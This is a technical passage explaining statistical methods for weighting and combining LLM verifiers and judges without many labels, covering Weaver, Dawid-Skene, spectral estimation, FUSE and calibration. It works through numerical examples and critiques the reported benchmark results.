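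One per cent of MATH500 gives 500 labelled answers, far more than the 34 parameters, but they come from only five questions. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so these provide less information than 500 independent answers would. The generator got at least 90% of its answers right on 61% of the MATH500 questions, and at most 10% right on another 7%. Of five random questions, only one or two would have a real mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from.

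Weaver itself needs fewer labels because it doesn't use them to fit the weights. In the less favourable of the two conflicting tables described in the previous section, its results are identical with labels for 5%, 20% and 100% of the data:

| Selection accuracy, % | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for 1% of the data | 90.4 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 87.0 |
| Labels for 5% or more | 92.4 | 72.7 | 93.5 | 90.4 |

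### Calibrating the whole panel or pruning it

Li argues that labels are usually better used to calibrate every judge's contribution than to choose a small panel. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The study used four benchmarks on which judges choose the better of two responses. Each of 100 random splits used half the comparisons for fitting and half for testing.

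Li used log-odds weights to combine either all the judges or only the most accurate few, then calibrated the result with a three-parameter curve. The measure was log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.69.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
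| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel also beat the top three on every benchmark and the top ten on all but LLMBar. On RewardBench, it reached a loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five needed more than 300.

These losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 70.4% to 100% on the test half. The curve's only input is the panel's combined score, so it should not be able to correct all of the majority's errors. The most likely explanation is that nearly all the labels were the same, for example because the better response was recorded as 1 in every comparison. The curve could then predict 1 every time and almost always be right. If so, the differences in log loss are poor evidence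 about which judges to keep.

Even if the result is sound, it does not apply directly to best-of-N selection. Calibrating the combined score changes the probabilities, but as long as the calibration curve always rises, the candidates stay in the same order and best-of-N selects the same answer.

The accuracies before calibration are more relevant. The suspected problem with the labels would not affect them, because log-odds weights treat the two responses in a comparison symmetrically.

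| Accuracy before calibration, % | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, equal votes | 70.4 | 90.2 |
| All judges, weighted by accuracy | 70.7 | 91.0 |
| All judges, log-odds weights | 73.9 | 93.6 |
| Top ten, log-odds weights | 78.5 | 95.8 |
| Top five, log-odds weights | 79.3 | 95.9 |
| Top three, log-odds weights | 80.3 | 95.7 |

Log-odds weights beat equal votes by about 3.5 points on both benchmarks, and pruning added up to 6.4 more. Pruning probably helps because log-odds weighting counts the same evidence more than once when several judges rely on it. The full panel was overconfident on JudgeBench, where its log loss before calibration was 1.22, much worse than always answering 50%. Keeping only one judge may have worked even better than pruning, since the accuracies of JudgeBench's original 32 judges ranged from 54% to 84%.

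With enough labels to set the weights accurately, a weak judge can get a weight near zero, so it doesn't need to be discarded. Without labels, the weights have to be estimated from agreement among the verifiers, and a bad verifier can distort the estimates for all the others. Filtering out bad verifiers is therefore more important in Weaver than in a method with plenty of labels. Li still recommends dropping judges whose measured accuracy is more than two standard errors below one half, and those that fail to give a readable verdict about 30% of the time or more.

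### Ten labels per task

*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* compared four ways of combining verifiers, given about ten labels per task. It covered 26 tasks, 13 for furnished rooms and 13 for posters. Each task starts from a written description, such as one of a bedroom with identical nightstands placed symmetrically. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote 50 short programs that check a layout's geometry and accept it, reject it or abstain.

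A user labelled ten of 100 generated layouts, or more if the first ten didn't include both a good and a bad one. The researchers then compared an equal-weight majority vote, logistic regression, the single program that did best on the labelled layouts, and Weaver, which also used the votes on unlabelled layouts. They repeated this with three randomly drawn development sets and averaged the results.

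Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. They preferred it to accuracy because fewer than half the layouts were good on 23 of the 26 tasks, so a verifier could get high accuracy by rejecting almost every layout.

| Rule | Rooms: F1 | Precision | Accuracy | Posters: F1 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
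| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Best single program | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Weaver had the highest F1 score on 18 tasks, including five ties. It led because it accepted more of the good layouts. For rooms, it accepted 90% of them, while the other rules accepted 79% to 82%. Its accuracy was one point higher for rooms and no higher for posters. The majority vote had the highest precision in both groups, and precision matters most when there are many candidates. Weaver's F1 scores therefore don't show that it would choose better layouts from a large pool.

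Some of Weaver's lead may come from its filter rather than from the weights. Weaver failed with its usual filter, so the researchers used the labelled layouts to select programs for it, keeping those with an F1 score of at least 0.5, precision of at least 0.75, or rejections that were right at least 75% of the time. Only the Weaver method used this filter.

Logistic regression and the best single program were unreliable. Regression had the lowest score of the four rules on nine tasks, and the single program did on eight. On one poster task, regression scored 0.59 while the other three rules scored at least 0.90. The researchers report that both methods still varied a lot with development sets of up to 50 layouts, and that the extra labels did not necessarily help them match Weaver. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4 was given the labelled layouts and told to match their labels when it wrote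 the programs. Many programs would then do well on those layouts, so the labels can't be used to tell which will do well on others.

The majority vote was more consistent, but it failed when most programs were too strict. On a book-cover task, it accepted 11% of the good layouts, while logistic regression accepted 93%.

On five more tasks, which used existing room layouts from a public dataset, Weaver again had the highest average F1 score, 0.64 compared with 0.50 for logistic regression. But it had the lowest accuracy, 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best single program and 0.89 for the majority vote.

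In another experiment, a generator kept producing layouts until Weaver's combined verifier accepted one or it had made ten attempts. The only feedback it received was that the previous layout had failed. Over five room tasks with 25 layouts each, a person approved 65.6% of the results, compared with 23.4% with no verifier. The experiment did not include the other three rules, so it shows the value of the programs more than the value of the weights.

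When LLM judges replaced the programs, Weaver's advantage disappeared. The judges were GPT-5.4 and three smaller open models, which judged either a written description or an image of each layout. In all four combinations of task type and input, either the majority vote or the best single judge had the highest F1 score. For rooms described in text, the majority vote scored 0.49, Weaver 0.25 and logistic regression 0.11.

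## Estimating weights without labels, from how verifiers agree

Without labelled answers to check verdicts against, a developer can still estimate each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree with one another, provided they err independently. Two accurate verifiers then agree often, because both are usually right, while a verifier that guesses at random agrees with any other only half the time.

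### From agreement to accuracy

Code an acceptance as +1 and a rejection as −1, and let $Y$ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose that half the answers are right, that each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that the verifiers are conditionally independent. If verifier $i$ has accuracy $p_i$, the product $S_iY$ is +1 when its verdict is correct and −1 when it isn't, so its mean is $2p_i-1$. Since $Y^2=1$, the product of two verdicts $S_iS_j$ equals $(S_iY)(S_jY)$, and independence gives

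$$\operatorname{Cov}(S_i,S_j)=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

The true label has dropped out of the left-hand side, so a developer can measure it. Here are the values for the three verifiers with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6:

| Pair | Share of answers on which they agree | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| First and third | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Second and third | 0.54 | 0.08 |

To recover the first verifier's accuracy, multiply the two covariances that involve it and divide by the third:

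$$\frac{0.32\times0.16}{0.08}=0.64=(2p_1-1)^2.$$

The square root is 0.8, so $p_1$ is 0.9. The same calculation for the other two verifiers gives 0.7 and 0.6.

Two verifiers are not enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns. With more than three, each verifier belongs to multiple triplets. In a panel of 33 independent verifiers, each belongs to 496. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) solves every valid triplet and takes the mean or median of the results.

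A single triplet can give a very poor estimate when one of its covariances is small. With $n$ independent answers, the standard error of each covariance here is about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.04 for 625 answers. If the covariance of 0.08 is estimated at 0.04, one standard error too low, the formula gives the first verifier an impossible accuracy of 107%. More answers reduce this error, and unlabelled answers are much easier to get than labelled ones. Sampling 100 candidates for each of 500 questions gives 50,000 answers, though those to the same question are not independent.

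### Two solutions that fit equally well

The formula gives the square of $2p_i-1$, so it can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.9 from one of 0.1. The signs of the covariances show which verifiers are on the same side of chance, which leaves two solutions for the whole panel. In the example, accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing every verifier's accuracy and every label leaves the verdicts unchanged.

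A developer usually chooses between the two solutions by assuming that most of the verifiers beat chance. This assumption is false if the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The other solution is then the mirror image, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. The developer chooses the mirror image because two of its three accuracies are above chance. Every weight then has the wrong sign, and the ensemble ranks the candidates in reverse order.

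Fu and colleagues instead assume that the sources are better than random on average. In this example, that assumption leads to the right solution (mean accuracy 0.53) rather than its mirror image (0.47). It would fail for a panel with more bad verifiers. It is safer to test one strong verifier on some labelled answers, because once we know that it beats chance, we also know the sign for all the others.

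### From patient records to training labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on errors in patient records. They wanted to estimate how often each observer was wrong when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Guess the true labels, commonly by majority vote.
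2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates, and how common each label is, to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Recalculate the error rates with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Here is what happens to the three verifiers from the example with unlimited data, in a simplified version that estimates one accuracy per verifier and takes half the answers to be right:

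| Estimated accuracy | First verifier | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, majority vote as truth | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Second pass | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Third pass | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Sixth pass | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The first pass overestimates the weak verifiers' accuracy because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. With those estimates, the two weak verifiers could still overrule the strong one. On the sixth pass, the strong verifier's log-odds weight exceeds the other two combined, as it should, but its estimated accuracy is still well short of 0.9, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure".

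Each pass raises the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed verdicts under the estimated error rates. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the process often stops at a local maximum, where small changes to the estimates don't improve the fit but a very different set would. The result therefore depends on the initial guess, and a majority vote can be a bad starting point.

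Parisi and colleagues avoid the repeated passes by working with the covariances directly. Their formula also drops two of the assumptions above. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right and $\beta_i$ verifier $i$'s balanced accuracy. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S_i,S_j)=4\pi(1-\pi)\,(2\beta_i-1)(2\beta_j-1).$$

Verifiers may now have different error rates on right and wrong answers, which matters for LLM judges. Suppose half the answers are right, and three independent judges each accept 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, like the average judge in Iyengar's data. Any two of them agree 68.5% of the time, partly because they all accept most answers. Estimating accuracy from this raw agreement, assuming equal error rates, would give 0.80. The covariance subtracts the agreement due to leniency alone and gives the correct balanced accuracy of 0.71.

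The factor $4\pi(1-\pi)$ is 1 when half the answers are right and 0.36 when 90% are. It is the same for every pair of verifiers, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect their estimated accuracies. If 90% of answers were right and a developer assumed an even split, verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 would be estimated at 0.74, 0.62 and 0.56.

The method is called *spectral* because it reads the accuracies from an eigenvector. With an even split, the three verifiers' covariances fit into this matrix:

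$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.32&0.16\\0.32&0.16&0.08\\0.16&0.08&0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

Each column is a multiple of (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), the values of $2\beta_i-1$, and so is the matrix's leading eigenvector. The data give only the off-diagonal entries, because a verifier's covariance with itself is just the variance of its votes. Parisi and colleagues therefore first fill in the diagonal with values that fit the same pattern.

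They then use the eigenvector's entries as voting weights, here in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, compared with about 5.4 : 2.1 : 1 for the earlier log-odds weights. The two sets are nearly proportional for verifiers close to chance, but the eigenvector gives too little weight to very accurate ones. In simulations and on real data, Parisi and colleagues found that their weighted vote was typically more accurate than a majority vote and than most individual classifiers when errors were roughly independent. The weighted vote was also a better starting point for Dawid and Skene's procedure.

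Machine learning researchers later used the same idea to label training data, an approach called *weak supervision*. In *Data Programming* (2016), users write labelling functions, short programs that each label part of a dataset, and a statistical model learns the functions' accuracies without correct labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) built this into a complete system. In a user study, subject experts using Snorkel built models 2.8 times faster than with seven hours of hand labelling, and predictive performance was 45.5% better on average. This comparison shows the value of writing labelling functions, but not how much the estimated weights contribute.

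Fitting the early models took many rounds of computation, whereas the triplet formula gives the parameters directly. Fu and colleagues report that their system learned its parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier systems, with equal or better results. Three of them later worked on Weaver.

### How Weaver estimates its weights

Weaver applies weak supervision to verifiers, treating each one's verdict on a candidate answer as a vote on whether it is correct. A developer can revise a poor labelling function but can't easily change Weaver's verifiers, which are existing models. Some are also close to useless on a given task, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues first convert the scores to votes and filter the verifiers.

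Weaver then counts how often each pair of verifiers both accept, both reject, or split, with one accepting and the other rejecting. A panel of 33 has 528 pairs. The counts come from all candidates for all questions, so the method needs a large batch of answers, even though most of them have no labels.

The next step is to find error rates that would produce those counts. Let $\tau_i$ be verifier $i$'s true positive rate and $f_i$ its false positive rate. If the verifiers are conditionally independent, the share of answers that two of them both accept is

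$$P(S_i=1,S_j=1)=\pi\,\tau_i\tau_j+(1-\pi)\,f_if_j,$$

and there are similar equations for the other combinations. The share that one verifier accepts is

$$P(S_i=1)=\pi\,\tau_i+(1-\pi)\,f_i,$$

which holds with or without independence. Weaver starts from some set of rates and measures how far the predictions are from the observed shares. In the example, the first two verifiers both accept 33% of answers. Guessing an accuracy of 0.8 for the first instead of 0.9 would predict 31%, and the squared difference adds to the total error, or loss.

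Saad-Falcon and colleagues write the whole loss with matrices. $O$ contains the observed shares for a panel of $m$ verifiers and has $2m$ rows and columns, one for each verifier's rejections and one for its acceptances. The matrix $\mu$ contains the unknown rates, and $P$ has the shares of wrong and right answers on its diagonal:

$$\min_{\mu}\ \bigl\lVert (O-\mu P\mu^{\top})_{\text{between verifiers}}\bigr\rVert^2+\bigl\lVert \operatorname{diag}(O)-\mu P\mathbf{1}\bigr\rVert^2.$$

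The first term covers the pairs, and the second covers each verifier's own acceptance and rejection shares, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeatedly adjusting all the rates in small steps. Because the fit uses all the pairs together, it never divides by a single small covariance.

Once a verifier's acceptance share and $\pi$ are known, only one unknown remains, the difference $\delta_i=\tau_i-f_i$. If the verifier accepts a share $a_i$ of the answers, then

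$$\tau_i=a_i+(1-\pi)\,\delta_i,\qquad f_i=a_i-\pi\,\delta_i.$$

Information about $\delta_i$ comes only from the covariances between verifiers, so Weaver relies on the same evidence as the spectral method. It also has the same two solutions, because reversing the sign of every $\delta_i$ leaves the loss unchanged. When half the answers are right, the data can't distinguish a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones from one that accepts 30% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. An uneven split sometimes rules out one of the solutions. If 80% of answers are right, reversing the sign of $\delta_i$ for the first verifier would require it to accept 126% of wrong answers, which is impossible. In general, though, Weaver depends on most verifiers being better than chance, which is one reason for its filter.

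Weaver puts the estimated rates into the naive Bayes formula from the previous section to calculate each candidate's posterior, the probability that it is right given all the verdicts, and returns the candidate with the highest one. Suppose the verifier with accuracy 0.9 accepts only candidate X, and those with accuracies 0.7 and 0.6 accept only candidate Y. An unweighted vote would select Y by two to one. If half of all answers are right, X has a posterior of 0.72 and Y has 0.28, so Weaver selects X.

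### The labels that Weaver still needs

Weaver uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate the share of correct answers and set the thresholds for votes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take these questions from the test set, but they are too few to directly raise the reported accuracy by much.

One percent of GPQA is about six questions. The 70B generator gets nearly every sample right on some questions and nearly every one wrong on others, so the share of correct samples estimated from six questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

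An error of that size can change the weights. Suppose 30% of the answers are right but the labelled questions suggest 45%. With otherwise perfect data, the fitted rates for a strict and a lenient verifier would be:

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| True rates: accepts right / wrong answers | 80% / 20% | 95% / 50% |
| True log-odds weight | 2.77 | 2.94 |
| Fitted rates: accepts right / wrong answers | 68% / 13% | 86% / 45% |
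| Fitted log-odds weight | 2.66 | 2.05 |

The lenient verifier should have slightly more weight than the other, but it gets much less. If each verifier accepts a different one of two candidates, the ensemble chooses the other verifier's candidate when it should choose the lenient verifier's. The fitted rates reproduce the observed agreement exactly, so the loss would be low even though the weights are wrong. This could explain why, in one of the Weaver paper's two conflicting tables, accuracy is lower with labels for 1% of the data than with labels for 5%.

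### Separate weights for easy and hard questions

Weaver's basic version estimates one pair of error rates per verifier for the whole dataset. Saad-Falcon and colleagues observed that a verifier may be very accurate on easy questions and poor on hard ones, so they also estimated separate rates for each level of difficulty. They sorted the questions by the share of candidate answers that were correct, divided them into up to five equal groups, and fitted a Weaver model to each group. They also tried 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 to find the best one for each group.

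| Average selection accuracy, % | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|
| One model for all questions, threshold of 0.5 | 70.0 | 87.7 |
| Best grouping and thresholds found | 74.8 | 88.7 |
| The same, with a separate threshold for each reward model | 77.0 | 89.0 |

The 8B generator gained 4.8 points and the larger one gained 1.0. The 8B generator's gains were similar on all four benchmarks, from 4.2 points on the MMLU college subjects to 5.6 on GPQA Diamond. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest that smaller verifiers vary more in quality from question to question, and that the 8B generator's questions differ more in difficulty.

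These figures combine the effects of grouping and thresholds. A separate test with the 70B generator varied only the number of groups, and average accuracy fell from 85.8% with one group to 84.0% with two and 79.3% with five. On MATH500 it fell from 93.4% to 81.2%, not far above the 78.0% that a random pick would achieve. On GPQA it was 66.4% every time, which is odd for five different sets of models. The researchers report that more groups helped the 8B generator but give no comparable figures for it, so better thresholds may account for much of the 4.8 points.

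A likely reason for the 70B results is that grouping by difficulty removes the variation that agreement-based estimates depend on. If 97% of the answers in a group are right, the factor $4\pi(1-\pi)$ is only 0.12, and the covariances are close to zero even for good verifiers. On MATH500, about three of the five groups would have this problem, because the 70B generator answers most questions correctly almost every time. The 8B generator gets at least 90% of its answers right on only 15% of the questions, so each group has more of a mix of right and wrong answers.

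Sorting by true difficulty also requires the answer key for every question, so a developer could not reproduce these results in practice. Saad-Falcon and colleagues suggest estimating difficulty from a labelled subset, perhaps 10% of the questions, but did not test this.

### Probabilities that are too confident

A candidate with a Weaver posterior of 0.95 may be right much less than 95% of the time. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested several methods of combining labels, though not Weaver. They used 39 datasets labelled by people and a panel of eleven language models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They measured calibration by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

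| Calibration error, percentage points | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 human datasets | 12.0 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| Language-model panel | 9.2 | 17.1 | 12.0 |

Dawid-Skene is usually too confident, while majority vote is usually not confident enough when its confidence is taken to be the share of votes for a label, as Singer and colleagues do. For example, if nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the correct label gets 70% of the votes on average, but the majority is right 90% of the time.

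The evidence for language models is limited. It covers only two datasets, and the paper's text and table give conflicting figures for the one in the table, a set of 800 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The text reports calibration errors of 1.5 points for majority vote and 8.9 for Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene is worse calibrated than majority vote on the language-model panel in both the text and the table.

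Singer and colleagues prove that the posterior from Bayes' rule is perfectly calibrated if the data follow the assumed model and the error rates are correct. The posterior can be overconfident when the model treats dependent verifiers as independent. If a panel contains three copies of a verifier with accuracy 0.8, and half the answers are right, an answer that all three accept has an 80% chance of being right. A formula that assumes independence gives 98%, even with the correct accuracy for each copy. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that ignoring dependence can even push the posterior probability of a wrong label close to 1.

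The correction in the table is temperature scaling, which for a yes/no label divides the log-odds by a constant. Singer and colleagues choose the constant using labelled data. With a constant of 2, two candidates with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 get less extreme values of 0.88 and 0.75, but their ranking stays the same.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the candidates within a question. Temperature scaling, like the calibration curve in the previous section, keeps that order, so it does not change which candidate is selected, even when votes from copied verifiers have put a wrong one first.

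Calibration matters when a developer uses the probability itself, for example to stop sampling once a candidate reaches 0.95 or to withhold an answer when none does. If the posteriors are too high, the system will stop too early and return answers it should have withheld.

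## Estimating weights when verifiers share errors

The formulas in the previous section estimate accuracy from agreement. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes also agree more often, which raises their estimated accuracy. The formulas can therefore give the most weight to the verifiers whose errors overlap.

### A correlated pair

Take the verifiers with accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 again, with half of the answers right. The 0.9 verifier still errs independently of the others. The two weak verifiers now share some errors, so they are both wrong on 20% of answers instead of 12%. They agree on 70% of answers instead of 54%, which raises their covariance from 0.08 to 0.40. The formula for independent verifiers then gives the strong one

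$$(2\hat p_1-1)^2=\frac{0.32\times0.16}{0.40}=0.128,$$

or an estimated accuracy of 0.68. It puts the 0.7 verifier at 0.95 and the 0.6 verifier at 0.72.

| Covariance of the weak pair | Correlation of their errors | Estimated accuracies | Accuracy, estimated weights | Accuracy, equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.834 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.75, 0.82, 0.66 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
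| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68, 0.95, 0.72 | 0.700 | 0.770 |

An error correlation of 0.13 is enough to turn the weighted vote into a simple majority. At 0.36, the weighted vote always follows the 0.7 verifier, so it does worse than a simple majority and much worse than the strong verifier alone. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 on MNLI, where Dawid-Skene also did worse than a simple majority.

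The wrong weights also make selection less accurate. Given one right and one wrong candidate, weighted voting with them picks the right one with probability 0.81, compared with 0.86 for equal votes and 0.90 for the strong verifier. Log-odds weights from the true accuracies would achieve 0.94 even though they don't account for the overlap either, so the estimated accuracies cause all of the loss in this example.

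More answers would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data. A better fitting procedure would not help either, since three verifiers give three covariances and three unknown accuracies, and here the wrong accuracies reproduce the observed verdicts exactly. Those accuracies therefore have the highest possible likelihood in the simplified version of Dawid and Skene's procedure, and Weaver's loss for them would be zero.

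Adding a fourth verifier reveals the problem. Suppose it has an accuracy of 0.8 and errs independently. The strong verifier's estimated accuracy is still 0.68 in the triplet with the weak pair, but 0.90 in both triplets that include the new verifier. If all four verifiers erred independently, the three triplets would give the same estimate.

Taking the median over triplets, as Fu and colleagues sometimes do, corrects only part of the error. The estimate for the strong verifier returns to 0.90, but the estimate for the 0.7 verifier stays at 0.95 because two of its three triplets contain its correlated partner.

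### Label-free methods on real verifiers

Lee and colleagues tested a spectral method that Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger published in 2015. It extends the method of Parisi and colleagues and assumes all verifiers are conditionally independent. On the Weaver group's data, which cover five benchmarks and two generators, it selected fewer correct answers than the naive ensemble in 7 of 10 settings.

The verifiers clearly violated the assumption. Some pairs of reward models were strongly positively correlated conditional on correctness, and others were strongly negatively correlated.

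Three more label-free methods did badly on the same data. One was Dawid-Skene. Another was a Gaussian mixture, which models the scores of right answers and of wrong answers as two multivariate normal distributions. The last was a 2016 extension of the spectral method that allows some dependence between verifiers. These are averages over the five benchmarks:

| Average selection accuracy, % | 8B generator | 70B generator |
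|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 43.4 | 63.1 |
| Dawid-Skene | 49.1 | 69.5 |
| Spectral method with dependence | 54.0 | 74.3 |
| Gaussian mixture | 58.1 | 74.0 |
| Naive ensemble | 60.1 | 77.9 |

The naive ensemble won 29 of the 30 individual comparisons. The exception was the Gaussian mixture on GPQA Diamond with the 8B generator.

A multivariate normal distribution can represent any pattern of correlations between pairs of verifiers, so the mixture's poor results suggest that allowing for dependence is not enough. Fitting the mixture separates the answers into two groups whose scores fit two normal distributions, but those groups may not be the right and wrong answers.

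### How FUSE works

FUSE (Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling) is Lee and colleagues' method. It is designed to convert the scores into verdicts that are less dependent on one another, and it then applies the spectral method to those verdicts. It can handle each question separately, using only that question's candidates, or pool several questions.

The spectral estimates of error rates require only *triplet independence*, which means that the verdicts of any three verifiers are independent once correctness is known, though larger groups may still depend on one another. This is weaker than full independence, but it still rules out every correlated pair, because any triplet containing the pair would violate it. The estimates therefore depend mainly on the conversion.

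To choose the conversion, FUSE needs a measure of dependence that doesn't use labels. Let $C_{ij}$ be the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts, coded as +1 and −1. Let $C_{ijk}$ be the third-order version, the average product of three verifiers' deviations from their means. With $\pi$ for the share of right answers and $\beta_k$ for verifier $k$'s balanced accuracy, triplet independence implies

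$$\frac{C_{ijk}}{C_{ij}}=2(1-2\pi)(2\beta_k-1).$$

The right-hand side depends only on verifier $k$, so the ratio should be the same for every pair $i$ and $j$. FUSE calculates the ratio for many pairs, takes its variance for each $k$, and sums the variances. A large total means the verdicts violate triplet independence.

Suppose 20% of answers are right, and the panel has the correlated pair, the 0.9 verifier and the independent 0.8 verifier. The ratio for the 0.8 verifier should be 0.72. It is 0.72 when calculated with the 0.9 verifier and either member of the correlated pair, but only 0.10 when calculated with both members of the correlated pair.

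FUSE then searches for thresholds that make this total small, changing one verifier's threshold at a time. For example, suppose two reward models give 0.6 to polished wrong answers and 0.9 to right ones. With thresholds of 0.5, both models accept the same wrong answers. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 removes these shared errors because both models then reject the wrong answers. If both models gave those wrong answers 0.95, no useful threshold would separate them from the right ones.

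The next step estimates the error rates. Pairs of verdicts give each verifier's balanced accuracy up to a factor that depends on $\pi$, as in the previous section. Weaver uses labels to find $\pi$, but FUSE gets it from the third-order covariances. Let $v_k=\sqrt{4\pi(1-\pi)}\,(2\beta_k-1)$, which the pairs supply. Dividing the ratio above by $v_k$ leaves

$$\frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}},$$

which depends only on $\pi$. If 20% of answers are right and the verifiers are independent, the ratio for the 0.9 verifier is 0.96 and $v_k$ is 0.64. Their quotient is 1.5, and the only share of right answers that gives 1.5 is 20%. The acceptance rates then determine each verifier's true and false positive rates. FUSE drops any verifier with an estimated balanced accuracy below one half, a step that Lee and colleagues justify only informally but found helpful.

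FUSE next applies Bayes' rule to the verdicts of three verifiers to calculate the probability that an answer is correct. It repeats this for every possible triplet of verifiers, so a panel of 33 requires 5,456 triplets. The average of these probabilities is the answer's pseudo-label, which serves in place of a real label in the last step.

Averaging the triplets' probabilities limits the overconfidence that copied verifiers cause. If half the answers are right and copies of a verifier with accuracy 0.8 accept an answer, each triplet gives that answer a probability of at most 0.985, so the average is also at most 0.985, no matter how many copies there are.

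But the average doesn't correct for redundancy. In the earlier panel of nine, where eight verifiers had correlations of 0.9 with one another, 56 of the 84 triplets are drawn entirely from those eight, so the independent verifier doesn't affect two thirds of the estimates being averaged.

Finally, FUSE fits a logistic regression to the original scores. It chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_i(2\hat p_i-1)\,\hat y_i,$$

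where $\hat p_i$ is answer $i$'s pseudo-label and $\hat y_i$ is the regression's verdict, +1 or −1. Disagreeing with a pseudo-label of 0.95 therefore costs nine times as much as disagreeing with one of 0.55. FUSE returns the candidate to which the regression gives the highest probability.

Lee and colleagues prefer the regression over simply returning the candidate with the highest pseudo-label, because the regression smooths the noisy pseudo-labels and can include information other than the verdicts. It also uses the full scores, so it can separate candidates with identical verdicts.

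FUSE beat the naive ensemble in all ten settings. It differs from the older spectral method in its thresholds, probabilities and final combiner, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from reducing dependence.

### What FUSE's statistic can't detect

A small value of the statistic does not prove independence. If half the answers are right, the factor $1-2\pi$ is zero, so every ratio should be zero. This holds even with the correlated pair from the start of this section, because its errors are equally common on right and wrong answers. The statistic would therefore be zero despite the shared errors, even with the fourth verifier in the panel. Comparing the ordinary covariances across triplets would reveal the shared errors, but the statistic does not include that comparison.

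The statistic also does not detect dependence that affects every verifier equally. If all verifiers have the same error rates and every group of a given size has the same dependence, all the ratios are equal and the variance is zero.

The failure is more serious when the verifiers respond to something other than correctness. Suppose their verdicts depend on whether an answer is long, and are independent once its length is known. Every equation above then holds with "long" in place of "right". FUSE would find no violation, estimate how well each verifier detects length, and select long answers.

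FUSE assumes that most verifiers do better than chance. When it runs separately for each question, that must be true on every question. A tempting wrong answer may mislead most of the panel, and FUSE could then reverse the signs and drop the few verifiers that were right.

Handling each question separately also removes one source of dependence between verifiers. When a method pools easy and hard questions, verifiers that all do worse on the hard ones appear to share errors. But a single question provides far fewer answers to learn from. With 100 candidates, a covariance has a standard error of up to about 0.1, and the two weak verifiers' covariance would be only 0.08 if their errors were independent. The third-order covariances are no easier to estimate.

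Missing scores can create more shared errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, 8.6% of the scores were missing, mostly because of failed calls, refusals and length limits. Lee and colleagues counted each missing score as the lowest possible score. If a long answer exceeds several verifiers' limits, it therefore gets the lowest score from each of them, whether or not it is correct.

### Modelling the dependence with an Ising model

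Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence instead of trying to remove it. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with one another. With verdicts $S_j$ coded as 1 and 0, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is

$$P(S\mid Y=y)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}S_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}S_jS_k\Bigr).$$

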